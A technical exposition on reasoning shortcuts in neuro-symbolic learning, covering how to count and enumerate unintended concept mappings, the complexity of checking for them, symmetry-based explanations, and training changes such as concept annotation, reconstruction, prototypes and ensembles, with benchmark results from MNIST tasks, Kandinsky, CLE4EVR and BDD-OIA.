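- (0, 1) with the sum 1 requires exactly one of the two to be true.

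Every setting of the variables that meets all the conditions gives a mapping that fits every label. Here, only the intended mapping meets them, which agrees with the earlier count. Under exclusive-or, only the third condition remains, and the mapping that swaps 0 and 1 also meets it.

Exact counting can take too long for large formulas, so approximate counters estimate the number instead. They usually guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, for example, a true count of 36 gives an estimate between 20 and 65 at least 80% of the time. This is accurate enough to distinguish a task with thousands of shortcuts from one with billions. To find out whether a task has any shortcuts, a designer can avoid estimation and use a solver to search for a single mapping other than the intended one.

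The size of the formula depends on which true concepts each predicted concept can depend on. An unrestricted extractor for k yes-or-no concepts needs k variables for each of the 2^k true vectors, which is about 44 million variables for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA. If each predicted concept depends only on its own true value, two variables per concept are enough, or 42 in total. Counting is therefore practical on such tasks only if we assume this restriction.

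Assuming that the extractor reads each concept separately can hide shortcuts. Suppose the data for the driving task contain every combination of pedestrians and red lights. A clear road has the label "go", so under this assumption the extractor can never report a concept that is absent. A scene with only a pedestrian has the label "stop", so the extractor must detect the pedestrian, and the same holds for red lights. A count that assumes separate reading therefore finds no shortcuts. It misses the shortcut that reports a pedestrian as a red light, because that shortcut's red-light output depends on both true concepts. A count of zero rules out shortcuts only if the network's architecture enforces separate reading.

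Even with separate reading, the formula needs a condition for every concept vector in the support. Takemura and colleagues object that this is infeasible for Kandinsky, a benchmark about patterns of geometric shapes, because its 18 three-valued concepts allow 3¹⁸ (about 387 million) vectors. They use a small set of constraints instead.

### Swapping two values

Their constraint problem resembles He and Li's, and in a digit task it again has one variable Vᵢ for the reading of each digit i. Most of their theory covers only one-to-one mappings, in which no two digits share a reading.

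A simple way to look for a shortcut is to swap two values in the intended mapping and check whether all the constraints still hold. Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints discriminative if swapping two values in a valid mapping never produces another valid mapping. In their first example, the digits are 0 to 3 and the data provide only two equations, V₀ + V₃ = 3 and V₁ + V₂ = 3. Swapping the values 1 and 2 leaves both sums unchanged, so these constraints are not discriminative.

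A task without shortcuts must satisfy discrimination. Swapping two concepts in a one-to-one mapping always produces a different mapping, so if the intended mapping is the only valid one, every swap must violate some constraint. For ten digits, a designer has only 45 swaps to test.

Passing the test does not prove that the task is safe, however. The counterexample has three digits, 0 to 2, and two constraints on remainders after division by 3:

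- V₁ has the same remainder as V₀ + 1,
- V₂ has the same remainder as V₁ + 1.

The intended readings (0, 1, 2) satisfy both constraints, and so do (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping two values in any of these three mappings reverses the cyclic order and violates a constraint. The constraints are therefore discriminative, but two shortcuts remain, each of which changes all three values.

The earlier task in which the label is the last digit of a sum is another counterexample. Its only one-to-one shortcut shifts every digit by 5, which swaps five pairs of digits at once. Swapping only one of these pairs would change some labels.

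Takemura and colleagues also examine whether the constraints connect all the digits. In the first example, no equation links 0 and 3 to 1 and 2, so each pair can change independently. Connecting all the digits is neither sufficient nor necessary for uniqueness. The remainder constraints connect all three digits and still allow shortcuts. In MNIST-Half, a task from rsbench with the digits 0 to 4, the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 leave the digits in two separate groups, yet only a single one-to-one mapping fits. It is an open problem which properties of the constraints would guarantee uniqueness.

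### Listing shortcuts and removing them

Since no simple test is known to suffice, Takemura and colleagues search for the shortcuts directly. They write the task in answer set programming and run a solver called clingo on it. The program has four parts:

1. It declares the outputs, such as the five digits of MNIST-Half, and the values they can take.
2. A choice rule gives each output exactly one value. An optional second rule gives each value to exactly one output.
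3. For each constraint, a rule forbids every combination of values that violates it.
4. A final rule forbids the intended mapping.

Before the search, the procedure checks that the intended mapping satisfies the constraints, since a failure means the designer made a mistake in the rules or the data. Every solution the solver then finds is a shortcut. If it finds none, the intended mapping is the only valid one.

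That conclusion depends on the optional rule in the second step. Without it, MNIST-Half has two shortcuts, which map the digits 0 to 4 to (0, 1, 3, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 4, 1, 2). Both map two different digits to the same value, so a developer can rely on the one-to-one result only if something prevents the network from doing this.

When the search finds a shortcut, a greedy procedure repairs the task. It picks an output that the shortcut gets wrong, adds a constraint that pins this output to its intended value, and searches again. In the example with two equations, eight one-to-one mappings fit. Pinning V₁ to 1 also determines V₂ and leaves two mappings, and then pinning V₀ to 0 leaves only the intended one. The paper's introduction says that the first pin leaves four mappings, which is true only if different digits may be mapped to the same value. In practice, pinning a digit means providing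 annotated images of it.

Takemura and colleagues prove that the procedure needs at most as many rounds as there are shortcuts, because each pin removes at least one shortcut. The procedure also implies a much better bound, the number of outputs. Every later shortcut must agree with the existing pins, so each round pins a new output.

If a learner can ask for the meaning of one output at a time, it needs at least log_r(k + 1) answers in the worst case, where r is the number of possible values and k is the number of shortcuts. Asking about every output on which the valid mappings disagree is always enough. In the example, log₄ 8 = 1.5, so the learner needs at least two answers, and asking about the digits 0 and 1 is enough.

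### How hard the check can be

Takemura and colleagues prove three results about the computation:

- Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete.
- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete.
- Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard.

The first result reflects the fact that a single shortcut, which a computer can verify quickly, is enough to prove a task unsafe, while no comparably short proof is known for showing that a task has no shortcuts.

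The proof translates any logical formula into a task. Each yes-or-no variable becomes two outputs and two values, "true" and "false". A one-to-one mapping can match these in two ways, so each mapping encodes a truth assignment. The constraints always permit the intended mapping, and they permit any other mapping only if its assignment satisfies the formula. An extra variable ensures that the intended mapping does not encode a satisfying assignment. Each satisfying assignment then corresponds to exactly one shortcut, so deciding whether shortcuts exist is as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, and counting shortcuts is as hard as counting satisfying assignments.

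To repair a task, the designer chooses from a list of candidate constraints, each of which may pin several outputs. Finding the fewest constraints that together pin every output is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

Therefore, unless P = NP, no algorithm can check every task in polynomial time. Some kinds of task can still be easy to check. For example, when the task is to add two digits and different digits may share a reading, the reading of one digit determines the readings of all digits connected to it by equations. A program then has to try at most ten values for each connected group.

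### Results on eight benchmarks

Takemura and colleagues tested both procedures on eight tasks from rsbench and stopped each search after it found 10,000 shortcuts. They ran the repairs with merged readings allowed, and compared the greedy procedure with one that chooses at random.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, merging allowed | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Pins, greedy repair | Pins, random repair |
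|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kandinsky, reduced | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | Failed | 7.1 (80% of runs) |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 | Failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | Failed | Failed |

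MNIST-EvenOdd is the earlier task with 16 digit pairs, and the solver confirms that it has 35 shortcuts. The only one-to-one shortcut reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and reads the odd digits as even numbers. Two pins, one on an even digit and one on an odd digit, are enough because each of these groups has one free number t.

Every search took less than 0.6 seconds. This is weak evidence that the method can handle large tasks, because finding 10,000 shortcuts is easy when there are many. Proving that a large task has none is hard, and the two tasks for which the solver proved uniqueness have only four and five outputs.

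For the four tasks without digits, the constraints came from two to eight hand-made examples instead of the full data. Adding examples never creates shortcuts, so if there are none with a few examples, there are none with the full training set. However, a large number of shortcuts found with a few examples may disappear once the rest are included. The BDD-OIA figures therefore do not establish that the real data set has 10,000 shortcuts. He and Li, who set up the problem differently, found 74,240 solutions for BDD-OIA.

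The repair of BDD-OIA pinned all 21 outputs, which amounts to annotating every concept, the work that training on labels is supposed to avoid. The failures on CLE4EVR and SDD-OIA are harder to explain. Takemura and colleagues allowed 100 rounds and relate the SDD-OIA failure to the NP-hardness of minimal repair. But NP-hardness concerns finding the smallest repair, and pinning every output always works. The greedy procedure as printed must finish within 8 rounds on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA, because by then it has pinned every output. The failures must have some other cause, such as a difference between the printed procedure and the program they ran.

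### Shortcuts that differ only by renaming

Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. They define a symmetry as a permutation of the values that keeps every valid mapping valid when applied to all the readings at once. In the remainder example, adding 1 to every reading, with 2 becoming 0, is a symmetry. Applying it once or twice to the intended mapping produces the two shortcuts. Shortcuts connected by a symmetry can be regarded as the same mistake with the values relabeled.

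Two tasks can need different numbers of pins even if the symmetries connect all the valid mappings in both. In the remainder example, one pin is enough. The example with two equations, where eight permutations preserve the pairs that sum to 3, needs two. A task whose only symmetry is the identity can still have shortcuts, because a permutation may turn one valid mapping into another without keeping every valid mapping valid.

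In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, a preprint of August 2026, Xin Xu objects that this definition does not fit four of the eight benchmarks. The definition applies one permutation to a single set of values that all outputs share, and it requires as many values as outputs. CLE4EVR shows two objects, each with a colour, shape, material and size. In the public version these attributes have 2, 3, 2 and 3 values, and no permutation can sensibly treat a colour and a shape as the same kind of value. BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts, one of which follows from four of the others, so it has 20 independent concepts but only two values.

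To measure the effect, Xu treats every concept vector with a given label as a solution and calculates the share of solution pairs that no symmetry connects. These pairs are called unexplained. In CLE4EVR, the label is positive if the two objects match in colour, shape and material, so the positive label has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 solutions on these six attributes.

The most direct way to make the original definition fit this task is padding, which numbers each attribute's values in the order of the configuration file and treats every attribute as if it had three values. Only one permutation besides the identity then preserves the solutions. It swaps the first two values of every attribute, exchanging red with blue, rubber with metal and cube with star, and leaves the toroid unchanged. This connects the 12 solutions in six pairs and leaves the other 60 of the 66 possible pairs (90.91%) unexplained.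 Listing the shapes in a different order can change which shape stays fixed, although the rule treats all shapes alike.

The corrected definition gives each concept i its own permutation σᵢ of its own values. A symmetry is then a list (σ₁, …, σₙ) such that

(σ₁(z₁), …, σₙ(zₙ)) is a solution whenever (z₁, …, zₙ) is.

An intermediate definition uses one permutation for each kind of attribute, shared by both objects. In CLE4EVR, the objects must share permutations so that matching colours, shapes and materials still match. This leaves 2! × 3! × 2! = 24 symmetries, which connect all 12 solutions, so they explain every pair.

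| Permutations | Unexplained pairs, six attributes in the rule | Unexplained pairs, sizes included |
|---|---|---|
| One for everything, after padding | 90.91% | 99.07% |
| One for each kind of attribute | 0% | 44.86% |
| One for each attribute of each object | 0% | 0% |

According to the preprint's abstract, every well-defined version gives 0%, but this is true only if the sizes are left out. Including them changes the result even though the rule ignores size, because a shared permutation cannot turn two equal sizes into two different ones. The appropriate version depends on the network. The second row corresponds to a classifier that takes both objects as input, and the third to separate classifiers for each object.

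The objection that the original definition of symmetry does not fit these benchmarks is sound, but the 90.91% figure comes from an extension that Xu constructed. After padding, there are six attributes and only three values, so there is no one-to-one mapping for the original definition to measure. Takemura and colleagues published no symmetry figures for CLE4EVR, and Xu does not dispute their count of 5,759 shortcuts under their own encoding. Takemura and colleagues' search procedure and complexity results do not use the definition of symmetry.

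A result of 0% also does not mean that the label determines the concepts, since 12 concept vectors still share that label. The corrected definition does not always give 0% either. In Kandinsky, where one pair among three objects must match, 81.99% of solution pairs remain unexplained, because no symmetry turns a match between the first two objects into a match between the first and the third. For products of two digits, the symmetries connect all solutions for every label except 0. The 19 digit pairs with the product 0 fall into three groups: (0, 0), the nine pairs where only the first digit is 0, and the nine where only the second digit is 0. This leaves 57.89% of the solution pairs for this label unexplained.

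### An exact result for yes-or-no concepts

If every concept is yes-or-no, a symmetry flips the values of some fixed set of concepts. Flipping at least one concept always changes a vector, so each solution is connected to the same number of others. With n ≥ 2 solutions and g symmetries, including the identity,

share of unexplained pairs = 1 − (g − 1) / (n − 1).

The symmetries explain every pair exactly when g = n. Xu proves that this happens if and only if the solutions form an affine set, meaning that they are the full solution set of a system of equations, each fixing the exclusive-or of some concepts.

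Exclusive-or is the simplest case. The label 1 has the solutions (0, 1) and (1, 0), and flipping both bits exchanges them, so g = n = 2 and the share is 0%. Under "or", the label 1 has three solutions. A group of flips would divide these into sets whose size equals the number of flips in the group, counting the identity. That number is always a power of 2, and 3 is odd, so the group contains only the identity and the share is 100%. The driving rule also joins pedestrians and red lights with "or", so no renaming accounts for the shortcut that reports every pedestrian as a red light.

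In BDD-OIA, g = 2 for all eight combinations of actions that the rules can produce. Each combination has between 294 and 812,250 solutions, so between 99.66% and 99.9999% of pairs are unexplained. The only symmetry besides the identity flips the concept "follow". The written rules list "follow" as a reason to move forward, but the road is clear whenever the car does not have to stop, and a clear road is already a sufficient reason to move forward. Since "follow" never changes an action, a network cannot learn to recognise it from any number of action labels.

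A designer could leave such a concept out or annotate it directly, but it can be hard to find. For rules written as logical circuits, deciding whether a given yes-or-no concept has no effect on the label is also coNP-complete. In the rule "x and F", for example, the concept x has no effect exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula F. The rules of BDD-OIA are small enough to check all 2²⁰ (about one million) combinations of concepts.

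## Changes to training that carry a proof

A developer whose task has shortcuts can change the training data, the loss or the network. The counting formula shows the effect of many of these changes, because each one either adds a condition that a mapping must meet or shrinks the set A of mappings that the network can express. For other changes, Yang and colleagues bound the shortcut risk. Some common remedies have no proof, including contrastive learning and entropy terms (which spread predictions over all concept values), according to an overview by Marconato and colleagues.

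### Concept labels

The most direct change is to annotate the concepts in some training images and penalise the network for contradicting the annotations. In the 2023 paper on the driving example, Marconato and colleagues prove that a deterministic mapping minimises this penalty exactly when it gets every annotated concept right in every annotated vector. The proof assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the annotations are correct.

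For an unrestricted extractor and full support, let a_y be the number of concept vectors with the label y that the developer has annotated. The number of mappings that fit both the labels and the annotations is then

the product of n_y^(n_y − a_y) over all labels.

Marconato and colleagues derived this formula in an earlier short paper (2023). Each vector without annotations can still map to any of the n_y vectors with its label. In the exclusive-or of three bits, annotating seven of the eight vectors therefore leaves four mappings that fit the data, three of which are shortcuts. An unrestricted network can treat the eighth combination as a separate case, even if it reads the same bits correctly in the other seven.

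The number of concept combinations to annotate doubles with every yes-or-no concept. BDD-OIA's 20 independent concepts have about a million combinations, but the dataset has only 16,000 training frames, so even annotating every frame could not cover them all.

With a shared classifier, an annotation made in one combination also applies to all the others. In digit addition, annotating all ten digits is always enough to guarantee the intended mapping, and the sums can reduce the number of digits that need annotation. In the task with 16 digit pairs, annotating the 4s and 9s leaves only the intended mapping.

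Training may still fail to reach an optimum of the combined loss. When Marconato and colleagues annotated the 4s and 9s in that task, the concept F1 score was 0.1% for DeepProbLog, 0.2% for logic tensor networks and 21.5% for semantic loss. None of these can have reached an optimum, because a network that fitted both the sums and the annotations would have read all ten digits correctly. Adding an entropy term raised the scores to 88.0%, 98.6% and 41.5% respectively, although this term has no guarantee of its own.

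### Reading parts separately

Restricting the network reduces the number of mappings it can express and requires no annotation. For two digits, an unrestricted extractor can express 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ deterministic mappings, two separate classifiers can express 10²⁰, and one shared classifier can express 10¹⁰. Whether any shortcuts remain depends on the task, as in the earlier counts for exclusive-or and digit addition.

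Reading each object separately may not rule out shortcuts if the objects don't share a classifier. If each of three bits has its own classifier, flipping the readings of any two bits preserves their exclusive-or, so there are three shortcuts, one for each pair. A shared classifier has no shortcuts here because it cannot flip only two of the bits. Adding two digits does not require a shared classifier if all pairs of digits occur. A shortcut would require one classifier to add a constant t to every digit and the other to subtract it, but the readings stay between 0 and 9 only if t = 0.

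Marconato and colleagues tested separate reading on exclusive-or and digit addition, using training data that included every combination. They kept training until they had 30 networks with near-optimal likelihood for each method. None of the networks trained with separate reading learned a shortcut, while without it all the exclusive-or networks and between 83% and 100% of the digit-addition networks did.

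The guarantee requires the parts to be separate in the input, so it does not cover two outputs that are both computed from the whole photograph. An object detector can divide a street scene into regions, but the proof does not cover the detector's mistakes.

### Reconstructing the input

A reconstruction penalty does not need annotations either. A second network, the decoder, redraws the image from the predicted concepts, and training penalises differences from the original. Marconato and colleagues prove that a deterministic mapping minimises the penalty exactly when it sends different concept vectors in the support to different vectors.

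The same digit can be handwritten in different ways, so the extractor also outputs style variables for the decoder. The proof assumes that these variables contain only style. Otherwise, the network could store the digit's identity in them and reconstruct the image perfectly whatever concepts it predicted.

For an unrestricted extractor and full support, reconstruction reduces the number of fitting mappings from the product of n_y^(n_y) to the product of n_y!, because no two vectors may share a reading. It also requires one fewer annotated vector per label, since the last vector can only take the remaining reading.

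| Task | Fitting mappings, labels only | Fitting mappings with reconstruction | Vectors to annotate for a unique mapping | The same with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two bits | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 16 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Exclusive-or of three bits | 65,536 | 576 | 8 | 6 |
| Driving task, three concepts | 186,624 | 1,440 | 8 | 6 |
| Sum of two digits | 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ | 98 | 81 |

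When the support has gaps, the result depends on the decoder. In the two-sum example, the two pairs have different sums, so every mapping that fits already gives them different concept vectors. A decoder that takes the whole vector as input therefore rules out none of the 60 solutions. The overview's claim that reconstruction stops a 2 and a 5 from sharing the reading 4 holds only if the decoder redraws each image from its own digit alone. With such a decoder, all four readings must differ, which leaves 36 solutions, including the original shortcut.

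Here too, training can fall short of the optimum. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) added the penalty to three methods on the task with 16 digit pairs, and the networks used only three of the ten digit values. Three values can form only nine pairs, so the networks must have read some of the 16 pairs as the same pair. Either training did not minimise the penalty, or the style variables encoded the information missing from the concepts.

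### Several tasks at once

A developer can also train one extractor on several tasks, using more task labels in place of concept annotations. Marconato and colleagues prove that if the tasks share the same true concepts and each meets the earlier assumptions about the data, a deterministic mapping is optimal for the joint loss exactly when it fits every task.

In the driving example, the second task could be to predict the correct action for an ambulance in an emergency, so that every training scene has one label for ordinary traffic and one for an emergency. In an emergency the ambulance stops only for pedestrians, so the second label shows whether there is one. The number of mappings that fit the labels falls from 186,624 to 2² × 2² × 4⁴ = 4,096, and all of these identify pedestrians correctly. They can still get the lights wrong, for example by missing a red light when there is also a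 pedestrian.

An extra rule for the same task can be less effective. The overview suggests separating pedestrians from red lights with the rule that red and green lights never occur together. This rules out two concept vectors and leaves 2² × 4⁴ = 1,024 fitting mappings. An unrestricted extractor can still report a pedestrian at a green light as a red light if it also stops reporting the green light.

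For the two-sum example, the overview proposes adding each pair's product as a second label. The images of a 4 and a 5 then have the labels 9 and 20, and those of a 3 and a 2 have 5 and 6. Sums and products don't depend on the order of the digits, so the first pair can be read as (4, 5) or (5, 4) and the second as (3, 2) or (2, 3). Four mappings therefore fit the labels, and three of them are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues are wrong to claim that only the intended mapping fits.

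One more example can remove all three, but it must be the right one.

| Additional pair of images | Mappings left if its label is the sum | Mappings left if its labels are the sum and product |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 2 | 2 |

A training example with a 4 and a 2 and the sum 6 is enough to rule out the other readings still allowed, since they give 7 or 8. An example with a 5 and a 2 and the sum 7 is not enough, because swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 gives 4 + 3, which is also 7. An example with two 4s distinguishes 4 from 5 but not 2 from 3.

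Alternatively, the developer can add a task in which order matters. In the overview's example, labels for the sum and for whether the first digit is larger leave 15 of the 60 solutions. Adding the product as a third label leaves only the intended mapping and requires no additional images.

In the 2023 experiment with sums and products, the training data contained three kinds of digit pair instead of two. The concept F1 score was at most 0.1% after training on sums alone and between 38% and 78% after training on products alone. After training on both, it was at least 98% for all three methods.

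### Limiting the extractor's confidence

Smoothing prevents the extractor from becoming too certain. Yang and colleagues require that, for every input x, the most probable concept vector be at most η times as probable as the least probable one. They prove that the average shortcut risk is then at most

½ log(V − D) + ½ log V + log η.

V is the number of concept vectors and D is the knowledge complexity, so V − D is the average number of vectors compatible with the label. For the sum of two uniform digits with η = 10, the bound is 0.95 + 2.30 + 2.30 = 5.6. A version for finite samples adds terms for sampling error and the network's flexibility.

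A direct argument gives a smaller bound. Every other compatible vector is at most η times as probable as the true one, so the label is at most 1 + (n_y − 1)η times as probable as the true vector. By Jensen's inequality, the average shortcut risk is at most log(1 + (V − D − 1)η), which is 4.1 in the example.

Smoothing excludes one-hot shortcuts, which give one wrong vector probability 1 and all others probability 0, because the ratio is then infinite. Close approximations to mixtures of shortcuts remain. In exclusive-or with η = 49, the extractor can give (0, 1) and (1, 0) probability 0.49 each and the two equal pairs 0.01 each. The label 1 then has probability 0.98, but the extractor cannot tell which bit is 1. (The overview uses an exact half-and-half mixture as its example. This violates the condition of Yang and colleagues, because it gives the equal pairs probability 0.)

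Smoothing even favours such mixtures. Under the limit η, an unrestricted extractor maximises the label's probability by making all compatible vectors, including the true one, equally probable and every other vector η times less probable. In digit addition, this optimal extractor has an average shortcut risk of 1.8 for every η.

The limit also reduces label accuracy. When both images show 0, only one pair of digits is compatible with the label, and its probability can be at most η/(η + 99), or 9% for η = 10. Raising this to 99% requires η ≈ 9,800, at which point Yang and colleagues' upper bound on the average shortcut risk is 12.4.

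### Pretraining the extractor

For a pretrained extractor, Yang and colleagues assume that every wrong concept vector has probability at most ε on every input. Their bound on the average shortcut risk is

½ log(V − D) + (V − 1)ε² / (2(1 − (V − 1)ε)²).

(The denominator here follows the proof. The theorem as printed has 2(V − 1)ε² − 4(V − 1)ε + 2, which omits a square on V − 1.)

The first term does not shrink as ε approaches zero, although the shortcut risk does. With ε = 0.001 and 100 digit pairs, the bound is 0.95. But the assumption alone implies that the true pair has probability at least 1 − 0.099 = 0.901, so even the full concept loss is at most 0.10.

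The assumption is also very demanding. If ε is below 1/V, the true vector is the most probable one on every input, so the extractor already makes no mistakes. If ε is above 1/(V − 1), the true vector may have probability 0, and no bound is possible when its label fits other vectors. There must therefore be enough annotation to train a correct extractor before the training on labels begins, and the extractor must stay correct during that training.

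### Abduction with a suitable distance

Abductive learning can use knowledge of the concepts in the distance function that selects its training targets. Yang and colleagues assume that this function selects each wrong vector with probability at most κ on every input. They define the shortcut risk of abductive learning as the concept risk minus the abductive training loss, and bound its average by

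- η²(V − D − 1)κ for a smoothed extractor,
- ε(V − D − 1)κ / (1 − (V − 1)ε) for a pretrained one.

With uniform digits, η = 10 and κ = 0.001, the first bound is 0.57. The factor η² could be reduced to η, because the smoothness condition limits the ratio between any two probabilities to η. The bound would then be 0.057.

As κ approaches zero, the targets become the true concepts and the method becomes ordinary supervised learning. The distance function must therefore already recognise the concepts. A method that always picks the closest vector has κ = 1 if it picks the wrong vector for even one input.

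Another theorem covers a distance of zero, where the method selects uniformly among the compatible vectors. Abductive learning then has a lower shortcut risk on a given training sample than methods such as DeepProbLog, by at least (log V / (V − 1)) × (V − D − 1), with D estimated from the sample. This bound is about 0.27 for uniform digits. Takemura and colleagues cite the paper for a proof that abductive learning reduces shortcut risk with appropriate distance functions.

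However, this theorem does not show that abductive learning finds better concepts, because it compares two training losses of the same network. For example, an extractor that gives every digit pair probability 0.01 has a concept loss of 4.6, an average label loss of 2.8 and an abductive loss of 4.6. Its shortcut risk, which is the concept loss minus the training loss, is therefore 1.8 with the label loss and 0 with the abductive loss, although its concepts are equally bad in both cases.

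The choice of distance strongly affected results in experiments. Across the six digit data sets of Yang and colleagues, average digit accuracy was 54% with zero distance and 52% when the distance counted differing digits. A distance based on the network's own confidence averaged 58%, but reached only 4% on the hardest set, where it probably reinforced early mistakes. The distance based on the pretrained classifier from the earlier comparison was by far the best. The theorem does not explain this success, because the classifier's low accuracy makes it unlikely to meet the condition for a small κ.

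### Prototypes

Prototypes let a few annotated images take the place of many. Andolfi and Giunchiglia use a network that turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers treated as a position in space. A concept's prototype is the average embedding of its annotated images. The probability that a new image shows the concept falls with the squared distance between the image's embedding and the prototype.

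Training adjusts the embeddings to fit both the rules and the annotated images. For an unannotated image, the rules influence the embedding more through nearby prototypes than through distant ones. In one example with four animals, the error signals for an image of a dog are about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark". In a standard network, all four would be about 1.0.

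One annotated image per concept is guaranteed to leave as few shortcuts as annotating every image of those concepts, if the usual assumptions about the data hold and the concepts are separable. Separability means that all images of a concept lie closest to one prototype, and that different concepts have different prototypes. A prototype may still have the wrong name.

If a concept has one annotated image, its prototype is that image's embedding. The image is at distance 0 from the prototype, so it receives the right name. Separability then extends the name to all other images of the concept. If every concept has an annotated image, no shortcut remains under any rule. The guarantee therefore depends mostly on separability, which is much like He and Li's assumption that the classifier already groups the images correctly.

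The table gives concept F1 scores for DeepProbLog. Kand-Logic is a task about patterns of coloured shapes. For the first two tasks, the pretrained networks also received more than 150 altered copies of the annotated images.

| Task | Annotated images | No concept annotations | Pretrained on the annotated images | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums with 16 digit pairs | 10 | 4% | 55% | 96% |
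| Kand-Logic | 9 | 25% | 91% | 94% |
| BDD-OIA | 126 | 8% | 5% | 16% |

Prototypes helped most on digits, which form clear clusters. On Kand-Logic, pretraining did almost as well. The improvement on BDD-OIA is uncertain because the 16% has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A street scene usually shows several concepts at once, which makes them harder to separate by the position of the whole image.

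On Kand-Logic, the score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no annotated image and to 42% when two had none, even though the method places substitute prototypes near the known ones.

### Foundation models as annotators

Foundation models, large models trained on broad data, could provide concept annotations without human work. But Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that these annotations could add substantial noise to training (citing Debole and colleagues, 2025) and that the models make mistakes on even basic concepts (citing Wüst and colleagues, 2025).

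None of the guarantees above covers these errors. The count for concept labels assumes the labels are correct, and the pretraining bound is useful only if the true concepts are the most probable on every input. A foundation model used directly as the extractor would have to meet the same condition.

A simple bound still holds under zero-one loss. If the foundation model is wrong on a share ν of images and the trained extractor disagrees with it on a share r, the extractor is wrong on at most a share ν + r. A developer can estimate ν by checking a random sample by hand. If 500 checked images contain no mistakes, ν is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to images from the same distribution as the sample.

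The rules can reveal some annotation errors. If the annotated digits are 3 and 5 but the label is 9, at least one digit is wrong. But if a model consistently annotates pedestrians as red lights, its annotations still agree with the label "stop". Human annotations can have systematic errors too. In BDD-OIA, many frames that permit a left turn are annotated as lacking the concepts needed for it, and every version of DeepProbLog that Marconato and colleagues trained learned to predict those concepts as absent.

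### Reporting uncertainty

When no practical change to training identifies the intended concepts, a model can at least show which ones remain uncertain. In 2024, Marconato and colleagues introduced bears, a method that trains several extractors to fit the labels with different concept assignments and averages their predictions. If one extractor predicts a pedestrian where another predicts a red light, the average gives both an intermediate probability, while concepts on which all extractors agree keep a high probability. Five to ten extractors were enough in practice, and asking people to annotate the most uncertain concepts required fewer annotations than standard selection methods. A single extractor that predicts concepts independently usually cannot express this uncertainty. If it assigns probability one half each to a pedestrian and a red light, it also assigns probability one quarter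 to a clear road, so "stop" has a probability of only 75%. Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for most inference layers, independence prevents a model from expressing uncertainty between shortcuts. Their later diffusion model, NeSyDM, starts with all concepts hidden and reveals them in steps, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones. In their experiments, it matched or improved on bears in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data. Neither method removes shortcuts, and an ensemble whose members all learn the same wrong concept will still give it a high probability.

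## What trained models learn

The counting formula counts the concept mappings that fit every label, but a training run produces only one network, which may end up near any of them. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, semantic-loss models and logic tensor networks on four data sets and found shortcuts even when the training data were plentiful and unbiased. The next year, rsbench provided a common set of tasks, with images and the settings for generating more, but no trained networks. Each group therefore trains its own, so results can differ between papers because of the network or the training as well as the task.

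Comparisons within one study are easier to interpret. In the earlier experiment on addition and parity, DeepProbLog predicted both labels well but classified the digits far more accurately for addition than for parity. The shortcut counts are consistent with this. If all digit pairs occur, a shared classifier has no shortcut for addition. For parity, it can either preserve every digit's parity or flip every digit's parity, with five possible outputs for each digit. Excluding the correct mapping, this gives 2 × 5¹⁰ − 1 = 19,531,249 shortcuts.

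### One shortcut and twenty runs

A rule with exactly one shortcut gives a simpler test, because a network that fits the labels must have learned either the intended concepts or the shortcut. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* includes such a rule. In it, Upreti and Belle used the two unambiguity conditions of Wang and colleagues to predict how well a network can learn digits from their sum, product or bitwise exclusive-or. Bitwise exclusive-or compares two digits in binary, giving 1 where their bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 3 is 011 and 5 is 101, so the label is 110, or 6.

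As before, sums have a guarantee that requires comparatively few examples, and products have one that requires more. Bitwise exclusive-or, which gives every pair of equal digits the label 0, has no guarantee.

Upreti and Belle trained a shared classifier on 2,000 pairs of MNIST images for each rule and repeated this with 20 random seeds. Each pair had three candidate labels, one of them correct.

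| Rule | Guarantee | Pairs whose predicted digits give the right label | Digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Few examples | 95.6% | 97.8% |
| Product | More examples | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| Bitwise exclusive-or | None | 95.5% | 43.9% |

The 43.9% average combines two very different outcomes. About half of the runs classify more than 90% of digits correctly, and the others almost none. The mean and the standard deviation of 49.7 percentage points are consistent with nine runs at about 98% and eleven near 0%.

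The counting formula explains why no run ended in between. To fit every label, a model must read each digit as the exclusive-or of that digit and a constant, which must be the same for all ten digits. Only the constants 0 and 1 keep every reading between 0 and 9. The constant 0 gives the intended reading, and the constant 1 swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9. Upreti and Belle did not check whether the failed runs had learned this swap, but it is the only unintended consistent reading that fits the labels.

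A symmetry also explains why the two outcomes were about equally common. The classifier's ten outputs start with random weights, and only the rule connects an output to a particular digit. Renaming the outputs according to the swap doesn't change the probability of any label, so it doesn't change the course of training either. For every set of starting weights that leads to the intended reading, an equally likely set leads to the swap. More data or longer training cannot change these odds, but pretraining on a few labelled digits can, because it ties the outputs to digits before the network sees any exclusive-or labels.

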